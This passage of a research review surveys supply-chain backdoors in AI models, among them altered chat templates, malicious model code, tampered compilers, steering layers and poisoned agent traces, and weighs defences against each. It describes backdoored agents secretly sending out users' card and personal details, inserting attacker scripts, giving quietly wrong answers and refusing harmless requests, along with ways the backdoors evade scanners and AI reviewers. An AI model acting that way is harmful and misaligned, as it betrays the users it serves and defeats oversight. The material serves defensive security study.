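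Average accuracy was 89.6% with the unaltered template and no trigger phrase, and 14.8% with the altered template and the phrase. Either the phrase or the altered template alone changed accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points on average. The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth. For example, a model with the active backdoor said that Nikola Tesla's father had planned a career in medicine for him, when the correct answer was the priesthood.

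| Model | Accuracy with honest template, no trigger | Accuracy with altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 91.6% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 90.0% | 67.6% |

The larger Llama models did better on the ordinary task but followed the attacker's instruction more often. In the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models were also less accurate when the trigger was present. Skill at following instructions would be a natural explanation for the vulnerability, since the attack consists of an instruction, but the study does not establish that it is the cause. Qwen3-4B resisted the attack far more than any other model tested.

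A second payload made the models insert a web address the attacker had chosen. They never did this unless the backdoor was active. When it was, they included a visible address in about 90% of answers, an address inside an invisible comment in 81%, and an encoded address in 67%.

The four inference engines, the programs that load and run a model, were llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Only three of the 18 models ran on all four. Their results on the other three engines differed from those on llama.cpp by less than 5% on average, as expected if every engine runs the same template and passes the same text to the model.

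### When the model can act

An agent is a model that can use tools such as a web browser or a code editor, so a hidden instruction can make it do things as well as write them. In one demonstration, Fogel and colleagues ran a browser agent on a copy of Qwen3-14B with an altered template. The trigger was a pair of labels found on card payment forms, so the agent set off the backdoor simply by reaching the checkout page. In all four trials it sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three trials that involved no checkout, it sent nothing. (The shop and the card were fake.)

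In another demonstration, a coding agent built a web application. When the developer asked for a version ready for release, the agent improved the project but also inserted a script from the attacker's server without mentioning it in its explanation. The script ran for anyone who later opened the application, so the backdoor had spread from the model package into separate software that contained no model.

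The team also ran 3,868 episodes of two standard tests, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, with three models. On AgentDojo, the triggered backdoor achieved the attacker's goal in 60.9% of cases with Mistral-8B, 68.9% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the active backdoor, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. Qwen3-8B writes out long reasoning before it acts, and in most of its failures it either reasoned only about the user's task or ran out of space before it finished. The researchers therefore do not count its low rate as a safety feature.

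The paper's abstract is nearly right that the attack bypassed every defence the two tests offer. On Agent Security Bench, two defences left the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B at 78.7% and 82.0%, compared with 83.0% without a defence. A third, which adds warnings to the prompt, reduced it to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks. These defences were designed for malicious instructions in tool descriptions, emails and web pages, not in the system prompt.

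### The upload test

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several models with backdoored templates to Hugging Face, waited for the site's security scans and then deleted the models. The scans flagged none of them. They look for known malware, unsafe pickle code and vulnerabilities in model files, and a template that inserts a sentence contains none of these.

The team had reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

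A platform could have people review its templates, since the GGUF files on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct ones in April 2026. A recipient can also compare a template with the original developer's published version to find any added lines. Someone still has to read the differences, because the comparison also flags legitimate changes, such as a company's own system prompt.

### BadTemplate leaves the check to the model

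*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an altered template that adds the same instruction to every conversation, which is to give a certain label to any text that contains the trigger. The template has no condition that checks for the trigger, so the model has to find it, and a weak model can miss it or misapply the rule.

The experiments tested six open models and three closed ones on five text classification tasks. The closed models' templates could not be altered, so the same instruction was put in the system prompt. The results for the closed models show that they follow the instruction, but not that an attacker could deliver it to them in a package.

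| Model | Film reviews (2 classes) | News (4 classes) | Products (6 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target label by chance | 50.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 47.0% | 79.4% | 30.7% |
| Mistral-Small | 100.0% | 49.4% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 88.9% | 76.5% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 99.6% | 100.0% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini (closed) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

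The figures are attack success rates for a single-word trigger. Wang and colleagues did not exclude texts that already belonged to the target class, so the rates should be compared with the first row. By that comparison, the attack failed on Phi-3.5-mini for film reviews (47.0%) and on Mistral-Small for products (16.6%). The closed models followed the instruction almost perfectly.

The permanent instruction can also affect clean accuracy, usually by less than two percentage points, but Mistral-Small's accuracy at recognising spam fell from 77.3% to 51.8%, which is close to chance. BadTemplate is also easier to expose than the conditional template, because anyone who prints the finished text of an ordinary conversation will see the extra instruction. With the conditional template, that text looks normal until someone uses the trigger phrase.

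Hugging Face's checks missed these templates too. Wang and colleagues then gave 40 backdoored templates to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and asked it five times per template whether the template contained harmful instructions. It answered yes in 15 of the 200 cases and never flagged a clean template. An instruction to classify a text as "World" does not look harmful in itself, so the wording of the question may explain many of the misses. An auditor might do better by asking whether a template does anything besides formatting.

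### Two files that act together

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack on the software that processes a model's output. The attack is split between a script that builds prompts and formats answers, and a configuration file from which the script reads its settings. The attacker hides a marker in the script and puts two fingerprints in the configuration file, one computed from the marker and one from the whole script. When the script runs, it recomputes both fingerprints. If both match, it changes the model's answer before the user sees it. Otherwise, it leaves the answer unchanged.

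A scanner that reads only the configuration file finds two meaningless codes, and one that reads only the script finds no readable trigger condition. A reviewer who follows the data from one file to the other can still see that the script may alter answers, because its code must contain the instructions for doing so. Rewriting any part of the script other than spacing or comments disables the attack, because the second fingerprint no longer matches.

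Unlike the other backdoors, this one activates regardless of the user's input. Once both files are in place, the script alters every answer, though an attacker could presumably add a trigger phrase as a further condition. The marker's fingerprint also depends on a secret key that neither file contains. Someone must supply the key on the machine where the script runs, and the paper does not explain how an attacker without access to that machine would do this.

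Arif and colleagues tested the method on 15 deployments of language and image-reading models, using harmless payloads such as a banner above the answer. The two checks worked every time and added less than 0.5% to the running time. Accuracy on tasks with a fixed set of answers changed by less than two percentage points. The team also uploaded a demonstration application to Hugging Face, where it triggered no security warning.

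| Defence | Payload still took effect |
|---|---|
| None | 90–100% |
| Inspecting the configuration file | 71–80% |
| Scanning the script | 69–78% |
| Filtering prompts and answers | 66–76% |
| Signing only the weights or other parts of the package | 73–82% |
| Signing the whole package, including script and configuration | not measured; blocked in principle |

A digital signature lets a recipient check that a file has not changed since it was signed. Signing only the weights (partial signing) cannot stop a script from adding a banner, yet the payload rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in that test. Arif and colleagues attribute rates below 100% to the way software displays, parses or filters answers, but this does not explain why checking a signature should lower them. The results in the rows above partial signing may include the same unexplained drop. The prompt filter did best, but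 its payload rate was only 6 to 8 points below that of partial signing on each model, so its real effect may be small.

If the original developer signs the whole package, a re-uploader cannot alter the script or the configuration file without invalidating the signature. The developer could still insert a backdoor before signing.

The paper's own defence, TIF-BAH (Template Integrity Filter with Behavioral Attestation Header), has the same limit. Before each run, the filter computes a fingerprint of the script, compares it with a trusted reference, and blocks the script if the two differ. The header records which version of the script handled each request and whether the hidden condition was met, so that an investigator can later find the affected answers. In a controlled test with a clean reference, TIF-BAH blocked the attack and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. If the reference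 comes from the attacker, however, the filter will allow the malicious script to run.

### Model code that memorises secrets

Templates and formatting scripts affect a finished model, but many packages also include Python code that defines the network, and this code runs during training too. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face need such custom code. Their victim is an organisation that downloads a model and fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) on its own data, using a computer that can be offline throughout the fine-tuning.

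The malicious code scans the training data for strings that look like passwords, access keys or phone numbers. For each one it finds, it creates an extra training example that pairs a numbered query (the trigger) with the secret (the payload), and trains the model on that example repeatedly. The victim's own computer therefore plants the backdoor. Once the victim offers the finished model as an online service, the attacker sends the numbered queries one by one, and the model returns the secrets. Each answer includes a check code computed from the secret, so the attacker can tell real secrets from ones the model made up.

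People who train models watch the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. Training on extra examples would normally disturb it. The malicious code adds a term to the loss that always equals zero but has a nonzero slope. Training follows the slope, so the model learns the secrets while the displayed loss reflects only the legitimate task.

| Task | Secrets planted | Secrets recovered exactly | Relative loss in task performance |
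|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | about 170 | 98.4% | 1.0% |
| Medical questions | about 400 | 100% | 2.4% |
| Email subject lines | about 850 | 99.1% | 2.9% |

The secrets were synthetic and made up about 0.37% of the training text, a share based on the proportion of private data in one collection of real emails. The model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, could not store many more. When Li and colleagues raised the share to 0.68%, recovery fell to 66.9%, compared with 84.8% for a related model with 8 billion parameters.

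Four standard code scanners raised no alerts. The researchers then had two AI models review the whole project, Gemini 3 Pro 20 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 10 times. They asked for a general security review, with attention to anything that might corrupt the weights or the training data, but did not mention backdoors because an unsuspecting user would have no reason to. None of the 30 reviews identified a backdoor or the theft of training data.

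In the review that the paper prints, the AI did flag parts of the attack, but it treated them as poor engineering and recommended tidying up. It praised the project's security awareness, rated the unusual handling of gradients a high risk to data integrity, and called it confusing that one component both cached data and stored training samples. A user who asked what the stored samples were for would have been close to finding the attack. Li and colleagues accept that a person who traced the data through the code might find it, but they did not test an AI reviewer on that task.

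The attack also leaves measurable traces. Training took 13.8% longer, and anyone who measures how much each layer changes can see the unusual updates. Trigger inversion, however, recovered none of the numbered queries. Differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single example and adds noise, reduced recovery to zero. But it also erased more than half of the model's gains from fine-tuning on some tasks, and malicious model code could switch it off. Removing passwords and keys from the data before training is safer because the code then has no access to them.

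### Tampered random numbers

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and turn it into a picture in a series of steps, guided by the user's prompt. With fixed weights and settings, the picture x depends only on the starting noise z and the prompt c:

x = F(z, c)

A diffusion model's noise comes from a random-number generator in a supporting software library. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces that generator with one that always returns noise the attacker has chosen. The model's weights remain bit-for-bit identical to the official release. The altered library could arrive in a counterfeit software package or a ready-made system image.

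An attacker who expects the prompt "a photo of a cat" can try different noise in advance, keep the noise that gives the picture they want, and build it into the noise generator. A user who types that prompt then gets exactly that picture. In 100 trials on each of three versions of Stable Diffusion, the repeated pictures had a structural similarity of 1.00, the score for identical images. A variant of the attack that fixes the noise generator's seed works even if the model adds more random noise at later steps.

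The attacker has much less control when the user enters an unexpected prompt. Similarity to the chosen picture was then between 0.22 and 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 when the noise was truly random. On one of these models, two ordinary pictures made from the same prompt score about 0.18. The abstract's claim that the attack works independently of the user's prompt is therefore true only of this weak bias toward the chosen picture.

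The paper also calls the attack inherently undetectable, meaning that checks on weights, inputs and outputs miss it. But a user could detect this version by entering the same prompt twice. The tampered generator gives the same picture both times, whereas an untampered one gives two different pictures unless the user has fixed its starting value. An attacker could avoid this by tampering only when certain prompts are entered, but the code would then need access to the prompt.

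As a defence, the researchers took the starting noise from a quantum random number generator and passed it directly to the model, and the similarity between pictures returned to its normal level. You and colleagues name the operating system's source of randomness as a cheaper alternative. Either source works only if the attacker's code cannot intercept the noise before it reaches the model.

### Compromised training software

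An honest supplier can ship a backdoor if someone has tampered with the software that trained the model. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) studies extensions for training and inference software. Programs such as ONNX Runtime accept extensions from outside developers because no single team can support every kind of chip. To be fast, an extension works directly on the numbers in memory. During training, these can include the model's weights and the gradients, which are the calculated changes that training is about to make to the weights.

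The malicious add-on greatly reduces the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor. An accomplice contributes a poisoned example that carries a visible trigger and an invisible mark. When the add-on detects the mark, it increases that example's effect on the weights and replays it in later training rounds. A single poisoned example produced an attack success rate above 97% on three standard image collections. In comparison, the original BadNets attack on handwritten digits poisoned 10% of the training set.

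The add-on can also steal the developer's training settings, such as the learning rate, which may have taken weeks of computing to find. It hides them in the released weights or trains the model to reveal them when asked particular questions. Rahaman and colleagues recovered the settings without error in 19 combinations of model and data.

Five malware scanners did not flag the add-on, and the backdoor detection methods tested did not flag the models it had altered. A signature on the add-on would show who published it but not what it does to the weights. The finished model no longer needs the add-on, so its recipient gets a package with a backdoor in the weights and no trace of the software that put it there. ONNX Runtime gives add-ons the widest access during training, while an add-on for TensorRT, which runs finished models, receives only the inputs to its own operation.

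### A second task for an unmodified classifier

Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, describe an attack on a classifier that someone else runs. The attacker can only send images and read the answers, and changes nothing in the package or the training software. Their tool, BADAAS, builds a wrapper that alters each image before sending it and reinterprets the answer, so that the classifier performs a task its owner never intended.

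This is possible because classifiers often learn more about their inputs than their labels suggest. For example, a filter for sexual images may respond slightly differently to faces from different demographic groups. BADAAS searches for image changes that widen such a difference. It starts with random combinations of changes to brightness, colour, frequency and shape, tests them on the classifier, keeps the most useful ones, and varies and recombines them over many rounds. The second task cannot be more complex than the first, so the tool concentrates on questions with two possible answers.

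Cerreta and Costa used a wrapper to make a classifier of handwritten digits recognise letters, and to make a widely available filter for sexual images sort faces by demographic group. An attacker could use such a wrapper to run an illegal sorting system on someone else's computers, and the classifier's owner would appear responsible.

Cerreta and Costa call this a backdoor attack, but it does not fit the definition of a backdoor as hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted. The classifier F gives the same answer to a given image as it always did, whoever sends it. The attacker's private A and B run on the attacker's own computer, so other users are unaffected and the package contains nothing for a recipient to find or remove. The service operator could look for large numbers of strangely altered images, although they conclude that no current countermeasure is effective.

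## Backdoors in the network design, the graph and the compiler

A recipient who distrusts a supplier's weights can discard them, keep the network design and retrain it. Retraining removes any backdoor in the weights, including a trained trigger detector such as TrojanNet, but not a detector built from operations that have no weights. Later steps export the design to a graph file, round the weights and compile the result for a particular chip. An attacker can exploit any of these steps, and an audit of the original model won't detect the attack.

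### A pooling layer that responds to a checkerboard

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues built the first backdoor of this kind in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022). They illustrate it with AlexNet, an older image classifier. AlexNet's early layers turn the image into grids of features, a pooling layer shrinks each grid to 6 by 6 by averaging neighbouring values, and the last layers choose a class. The attack replaces the pooling layer with one that also receives the original image through an extra connection and checks it for a trigger. It checks the original image because the attacker can't predict how the early layers will transform the trigger after someone else retrains them.

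The detector computes

A = avgpool(e^(βx) − δ)^α · avgpool(e^(−βx) − δ)^α

where x is a pixel's brightness, from −1 for black to 1 for white, and avgpool averages over a 3-by-3 region. The attacker fixes β, δ and α in advance. The first factor is large where the region contains white pixels, and the second where it contains black ones. For example, take β = δ = 1 and α = 10, the settings the paper gives for a simpler version, and apply the power to each pixel. A white pixel then adds about 224 to the sum that the first factor averages, and a pixel of brightness 0.5 adds about 0.01. A checkerboard of five white and four black pixels scores about 125 × 100, or roughly 12,400, while a plain white patch scores about 2. The new layer adds this signal to the ordinary features. A small signal changes little, and a large one swamps them.

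The simpler version looked for a white block, which many ordinary photographs contain, so it could raise false alarms. These are a particular problem for the attacker because they also occur while the victim is training the network, and the network can then learn to subtract the detector's signal.

The researchers tested the backdoor in VGG-11, another image classifier, against BadNets and a "handcrafted" backdoor, which is made by editing a finished model's weights directly. The first test used the attacker's model as supplied, on a task with ten classes. The figures are for the best of 50 models per attack, since a real attacker could also choose the best one.

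| Attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural | 80.2% | 10.0% |

All three backdoors worked. The researchers then fine-tuned German road-sign models on Belgian signs. The handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one pass through the data and the BadNets one faded gradually, but the architectural one remained.

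In the hardest test, the researchers reset every weight to a random value and trained the networks to recognise 12 celebrities. The BadNets and handcrafted models were then no more sensitive to the trigger than a model that never had a backdoor. The architectural backdoor still cut accuracy on triggered images to the level of guessing, about an eighth of the accuracy on clean images. In the paper's printed examples, the network identified every triggered face as Will Smith. The design also made the network somewhat less accurate on clean faces.

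The attacker could not have chosen Will Smith in advance, because the output layer treats all classes alike. An attacker who doesn't know the future weights can cause an error but can't decide which one. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) solved this in the conference version of the paper by connecting the detector to a single output neuron. That backdoor produced the chosen class every time after retraining, but it needs an unusual output layer that a reviewer is more likely to notice.

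Comparing weights won't reveal this attack, because the victim may have trained the weights themselves. An auditor has to compare the network definition with the original developer's. The researchers suggest rejecting any design with a direct connection from input to output. Such a connection is most suspicious when it starts at the raw image and passes through no learned layer.

### Detectors built from logic gates

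The checkerboard detector had to be designed by hand and recognised only one kind of pattern. In *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed how to generate a detector for any chosen pattern automatically. They build it from NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1. NAND gates can express any logical condition, and each gate can be made from a few common network operations that have no weights. A random search found 1,067 exact ways to build the gate from four operations, and another 7,709 that were nearly exact. A scanner that looks for one known arrangement would therefore miss most of the others.

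They also prove that such a backdoor can survive any retraining. Let d(x) be a score that equals v whenever the trigger is present. They sharpen it into

d*(x) = (1 − ReLU(d(x) − v))^α · (1 − ReLU(v − d(x)))^α

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If d(x) = v, both brackets are 1 and so is d*. If d(x) misses v by 0.5, one bracket is 0.5, and with α = 10 the result is about 0.001. (The formula works only if d(x) stays within two units of v.) The backdoored network is then

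f*(x) = f(x)(1 − d*(x))

The trigger makes this zero whatever weights f has. Training on triggered examples with the correct labels doesn't help, because the gradient is multiplied by the same zero.

An attacker can also add the detector to a finished model. Langford and colleagues loaded trained weights into altered versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier with 92.96% accuracy. Precise detectors did not measurably reduce accuracy. Imprecise detectors, which gave a faint signal on clean images, reduced it by up to 2.2 percentage points.

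In one user study, developers recognised the suspicious components as backdoors in 37% of cases and preferred the backdoored model in 33% of comparisons. Language models were better than people at finding the backdoors. Comparing the code with a reference copy is more systematic, but it also turns up innocent differences. For instance, the ResNet-18 in PyTorch's model collection differs from the design in the original paper.

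Other researchers have made the triggers harder to find. *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022) uses a generator that produces a different trigger for each input, which hinders defences that look for one pattern common to all inputs. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2024) changes each pixel value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, so that nearly all the values become even numbers after rescaling and rounding. An added branch counts the even values and disturbs the prediction if there are enough of them. People can't see the change to the pixels, but the branch is still in the network definition.

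### ShadowLogic and the exported graph

Developers usually export a finished model from its Python definition to a format such as ONNX. ShadowLogic, a technique from the security company HiddenLayer, adds operations to the exported graph that check for a trigger and replace the output when they find it. DeepPayload attached a small trained network to detect the trigger, whereas ShadowLogic can use fixed comparisons.

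In *Persistent Backdoors*, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) tested whether such a backdoor survives conversion to other model formats. Their model was a small network that detects whether a camera image contains a person, and the trigger was a red square in one corner. They had ChatGPT write a check for the trigger into the model's Python definition, then exported the model to ONNX and converted it again to TensorRT, Nvidia's format for fast inference. The backdoor worked in all three forms, because a correct converter has to preserve what the graph computes, including the backdoor.

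They also fine-tuned the model on clean data and did the same to a model with a conventional backdoor, which they had planted by training on mislabelled images.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| ShadowLogic | 76.8% | 100% |
| ShadowLogic after fine-tuning | 77.4% | 100% |
| Conventional backdoor | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Conventional backdoor after fine-tuning | 77.3% | 35.7% |

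The clean model's 36.2% presumably reflects people it overlooks anyway. Fine-tuning seems to have removed the conventional backdoor completely, since its 35.7% is no higher than the clean model's rate, although Ring and Divyanshu describe it as losing more than half its effect. That backdoor was a weak comparison from the start because it lowered clean accuracy by nine points. The test covers one small model and comes from a company that sells a scanner for such backdoors. Still, the ShadowLogic result is to be expected, because fine-tuning changes weights and the trigger check has none.

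The check also requires a few pixels to be almost exactly pure red, so in practice the attacker has to edit the image file, as with the basic TrojanNet.

The reference an auditor needs depends on where the attacker intervened. If the attacker edited the ONNX file, the published Python definition is still clean, and exporting it again gives a reference graph without the extra branch. If the attacker edited the Python definition, the export will match it, and only a comparison with the original developer's copy can expose the change.

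### Steering a vision-language model

Overriding the output works well for a classifier, which has a short list of possible answers. A model that writes text or draws pictures needs something more flexible. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, change the model's internal state instead. Let φ(x) be the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. The altered layer passes on

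φ(x) + s·T(x)

where T(x) is approximately 1 if the trigger word is present and 0 if it is not. The steering vector s pushes the state towards the behaviour the attacker wants. To find it, the attacker runs the model on two small sets of examples, one showing that behaviour and one not, and subtracts the average state for the second set from the average for the first. A multiplier sets the strength. For a backdoor that makes the model refuse requests, 32 pairs of prompts were enough.

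The trigger check relies on a language model's tokens having whole-number identifiers. It subtracts the trigger's identifier from each token's identifier and passes the result through a smooth function that gives almost exactly 1 for a difference of zero and almost exactly 0 for anything else. The code therefore contains no visible "if" statement and has no weights that fine-tuning could change.

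When the prompt contained the trigger word "image", Qwen3-VL, an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, refused every harmless request in two test sets. LLaVA-1.5, an older model of similar size, refused 98.7% of the requests in one set and 99.8% in the other. In another test with the same trigger, both models called every harmful image harmless. Users of such models often type "image" anyway, so an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would need a rarer trigger.

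The attack also worked on image generators. The researchers replaced the letter "o" in "of" with a Cyrillic character that looks the same. On ordinary picture captions, the share of FLUX images that an automated checker flagged as containing nudity rose from 0.8% to 90.5%. For the older Stable Diffusion 2.1, it rose from 0.3% to 19.3%.

Steering was less precise in an image search. It raised the share of top results showing women from 15.2% to 65.1%, but the share of searches that returned the correct image first fell from 34.8% to 11.7%, so a user might well notice that something was wrong.

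Fourteen machine learning practitioners then reviewed clean and backdoored versions of the code for two models, Qwen3-VL and the image-search model BLIP. For the first 15 minutes they weren't warned about backdoors, and nobody raised a security concern. Eight preferred the backdoored version of one model, and ten preferred the backdoored version of the other. The researchers then told them that a backdoor might be present and gave them five more minutes. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP.

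The participants had only five minutes, but they started with the right files, which made the task easier than a real audit. The attack changed only 1% to 1.5% of each file, so a line-by-line comparison with the official version should narrow the search considerably. The steering vector is a second clue because it appears in the weights file as an array that the original model lacks.

### Detecting steering while the model runs

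Briglia and colleagues also built a detector that monitors the model while it runs. Adjacent layers usually have similar internal states, but the sudden change caused by a steering vector disturbs that pattern. The detector measures the similarity between each layer and the next, using 12 numbers for BLIP and 108 for Qwen3-VL. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data points, learns the normal range from clean examples alone.

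| Model and task | Triggered inputs flagged | Clean inputs flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP, image search | 1,386 of 1,500 (92.4%) | 9.93% |
| Qwen3-VL, refusals | 500 of 500 (100%) | 2.6% |

False alarms would be a burden in practice. If 1 input in 1,000 carries the trigger, fewer than 1% of the alerts on BLIP and about 4% on Qwen3-VL are genuine. The system makes alerts easier to sort by identifying the word that contributed most to each one. That word was the trigger in 94.0% of the triggered inputs on BLIP and 99.8% on Qwen3-VL.

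The detector reacts only when someone uses the trigger, so it can't establish before deployment that a model has no backdoor. The clean inputs in the comparison did not contain the trigger, so it is unclear how much of the BLIP signal came from the steering and how much from the unusual Cyrillic letter. Briglia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread the steering over several layers to make it less conspicuous.

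### ImpNet and the malicious compiler

A compiler translates a model's graph into machine code for a particular chip. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) alters TVM, a widely used neural network compiler, so that it adds a trigger check and a fixed malicious answer to any model it compiles. The training data, weights, network definition and exported graph remain clean. An attacker could distribute the compiled model or the altered compiler, or contribute the malicious code to a legitimate compiler project, disguised as support for a new chip.

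The trigger is a pattern of repetition in which some value must recur at certain positions and must not recur at others. In text, the value can be a common word, and only the spacing between its occurrences matters. The paper's example has seven spacings of up to nine tokens each, which gives 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, possible patterns. The pattern the researchers chose did not occur anywhere in Wikipedia. In images, the trigger occupies a low-contrast patch of 10 by 10 pixels. In each of the three colour channels, the attacker sets every value in the patch either to the patch's average or to one step away from it, which allows 2³⁰⁰ patterns.

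The attack succeeded on every triggered input and changed no output on clean ones. Clifford and colleagues conclude that black-box testing cannot find the backdoor. Their conclusion is convincing for the image trigger, but an auditor who knew the style of the text trigger could try 4.8 million patterns on a fast model. Clifford and colleagues themselves describe the text version as enough to deter a casual defender.

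They also examined a compiled language model with Ghidra, which turns machine code back into readable code. The backdoor had added three function calls and about 600 lines to a 12,000-line section. The compiler had given the functions descriptive names, but an attacker could remove these, and 114 functions in the same program already had no meaningful names. The researchers think someone who knew exactly what to look for could find the backdoor, but that inspection would not work in general.

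Auditors can check for a compiler backdoor by comparing the compiled program with one built from the same graph by a compiler they trust. This is hard because two uncompromised compilers can produce very different machine code from the same graph. Building the model twice with the same compiler makes comparison easier, but it can't rule out a backdoor if that compiler is malicious.

Another defence is to run each input through the model twice, once with a little random noise added, and look for outputs that differ completely. The noise destroys ImpNet's fragile trigger. But the check doubles the computation needed to run the model, and a more robust trigger could survive the noise.

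### When an honest compiler activates the backdoor

Computers store most fractions only approximately, so the order of steps in a calculation can affect the result. Compilers change that order to save time. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a compiler replaces ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two expressions are mathematically equal, but their computed values can differ in the last digits. In the paper's tests of three models, three compilers and two kinds of chip, compilation changed the outputs by at most about a millionth and never changed the predicted class on the 100 test images used for each model.

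Chen and colleagues turned these tiny differences into a switch. They divide the network at its first activation layer, which sets values below a threshold to zero, and then proceed in three steps:

1. They design a trigger that produces unusually high values in the first part of the network.
2. They run that part both compiled and uncompiled and choose a threshold between the two results for triggered inputs. The uncompiled value then falls just below the threshold and becomes zero, while the compiled value gets through.
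3. They train the second part of the network to give the attacker's answer if the value gets through and the correct answer otherwise.

Before compilation, the trigger had no effect on any of the six models tested, and four backdoor detection methods found nothing. After compilation with official, unmodified software, the trigger worked every time. On clean inputs, the compiled and uncompiled models always gave the same answers, so comparing them on ordinary test data would not have exposed the backdoor.

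An auditor therefore has to test the compiled model itself for triggers. This is difficult because trigger inversion needs gradients, and compilation usually removes the functions that calculate them.

They also examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face and found what they call natural triggers in 31 of them. They searched for inputs on which the model's two highest scores were so close that the compiler's rounding changed which was higher. These triggers show that a compiled model can give a different answer from the model someone tested, though they are not backdoors in the usual sense because nobody planted them.

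Quantisation rounds the weights to fewer bits, which gives the attacker much larger errors to exploit. If it rounds every weight to the nearest tenth, for example, 0.149 becomes 0.1 and 0.151 becomes 0.2. An attacker can start with weights that contain a backdoor after rounding, then adjust the full-precision values, without changing what they round to, until the backdoor works only once someone quantises the model.

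Clifford and colleagues list *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Models* (2021) as an early example of a backdoor activated by quantisation. They give its average attack success rate after quantisation as 99.7%, with no loss of clean accuracy. A volunteer who quantises a model for a hub could unknowingly activate such a backdoor, and the original developer's file would pass a test for triggers. The auditor should compare how the full-precision and quantised models respond to suspected triggers, and run any search for unknown triggers on the quantised file.

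### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

Backdoors can also evade formal verification, which might otherwise avoid the weaknesses of testing. A verifier tries to prove that a network gives the same answer for every input within a small distance of a given one. The proof applies to a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that an attacker can use this difference to hide a backdoor.

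Their simplest detector is a neuron that calculates ω + 1 − ω from left to right, where ω is 2²⁴. Just above that value, numbers in the common 32-bit format are two apart, so adding 1 has no effect and the result is 0. In 64-bit format the result is 1, as in exact arithmetic. The neuron's output therefore depends on the machine's precision, and the attacker can connect it to a part of the network that changes the answers. One such network classified handwritten digits with 98.11% accuracy at 64 bits and 0.11% at 32 bits.

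Other detectors respond to the order in which a machine adds numbers. With one of them, the same software on the same graphics processor scored 0.11% when it handled images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

The researchers ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on these networks. None detected the precision backdoor. Of the three backdoors that depend on the order of addition, all ten configurations detected the easiest, four detected the intermediate one, and none detected the hardest, although that one did not activate in any of the eight environments tested. Verifying in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the deployed network still rounds its calculations.

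These backdoors respond to the machine rather than the input, so a quick accuracy test on the deployment machine would expose them. An attacker could presumably require an input trigger as well, and an ordinary test would then miss the backdoor. The auditor has to compare the network as verified with the network as deployed, using the same chip, software, precision and batch size. Szász and colleagues offer no verifier that covers every environment. They expect that a practical verifier would need a machine that always adds in the same order, and would have to follow that order and the machine's rounding rules exactly.

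## Changing the weights, and what each method costs the attacker

An attacker who changes only the weights adds nothing to the package that a recipient could read, unlike one who inserts a trigger detector, adds a branch to the graph or alters a template. The file keeps the same operations and number of weights, and only some of the values differ. The attacker can find the new values by training, which takes data and computing time, or calculate them and write them into the file.

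### Poisoned examples for an agent

Developers often turn a language model into an agent by fine-tuning it on traces, which are step-by-step records of another agent using tools or websites. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured how many traces an attacker has to poison. One agent in the study handled customer requests for an online shop. In a poisoned trace, a harmless-looking notice appeared in the customer's record (the trigger), and the agent sent the customer's details to an outside server (the payload) before finishing the task as usual.

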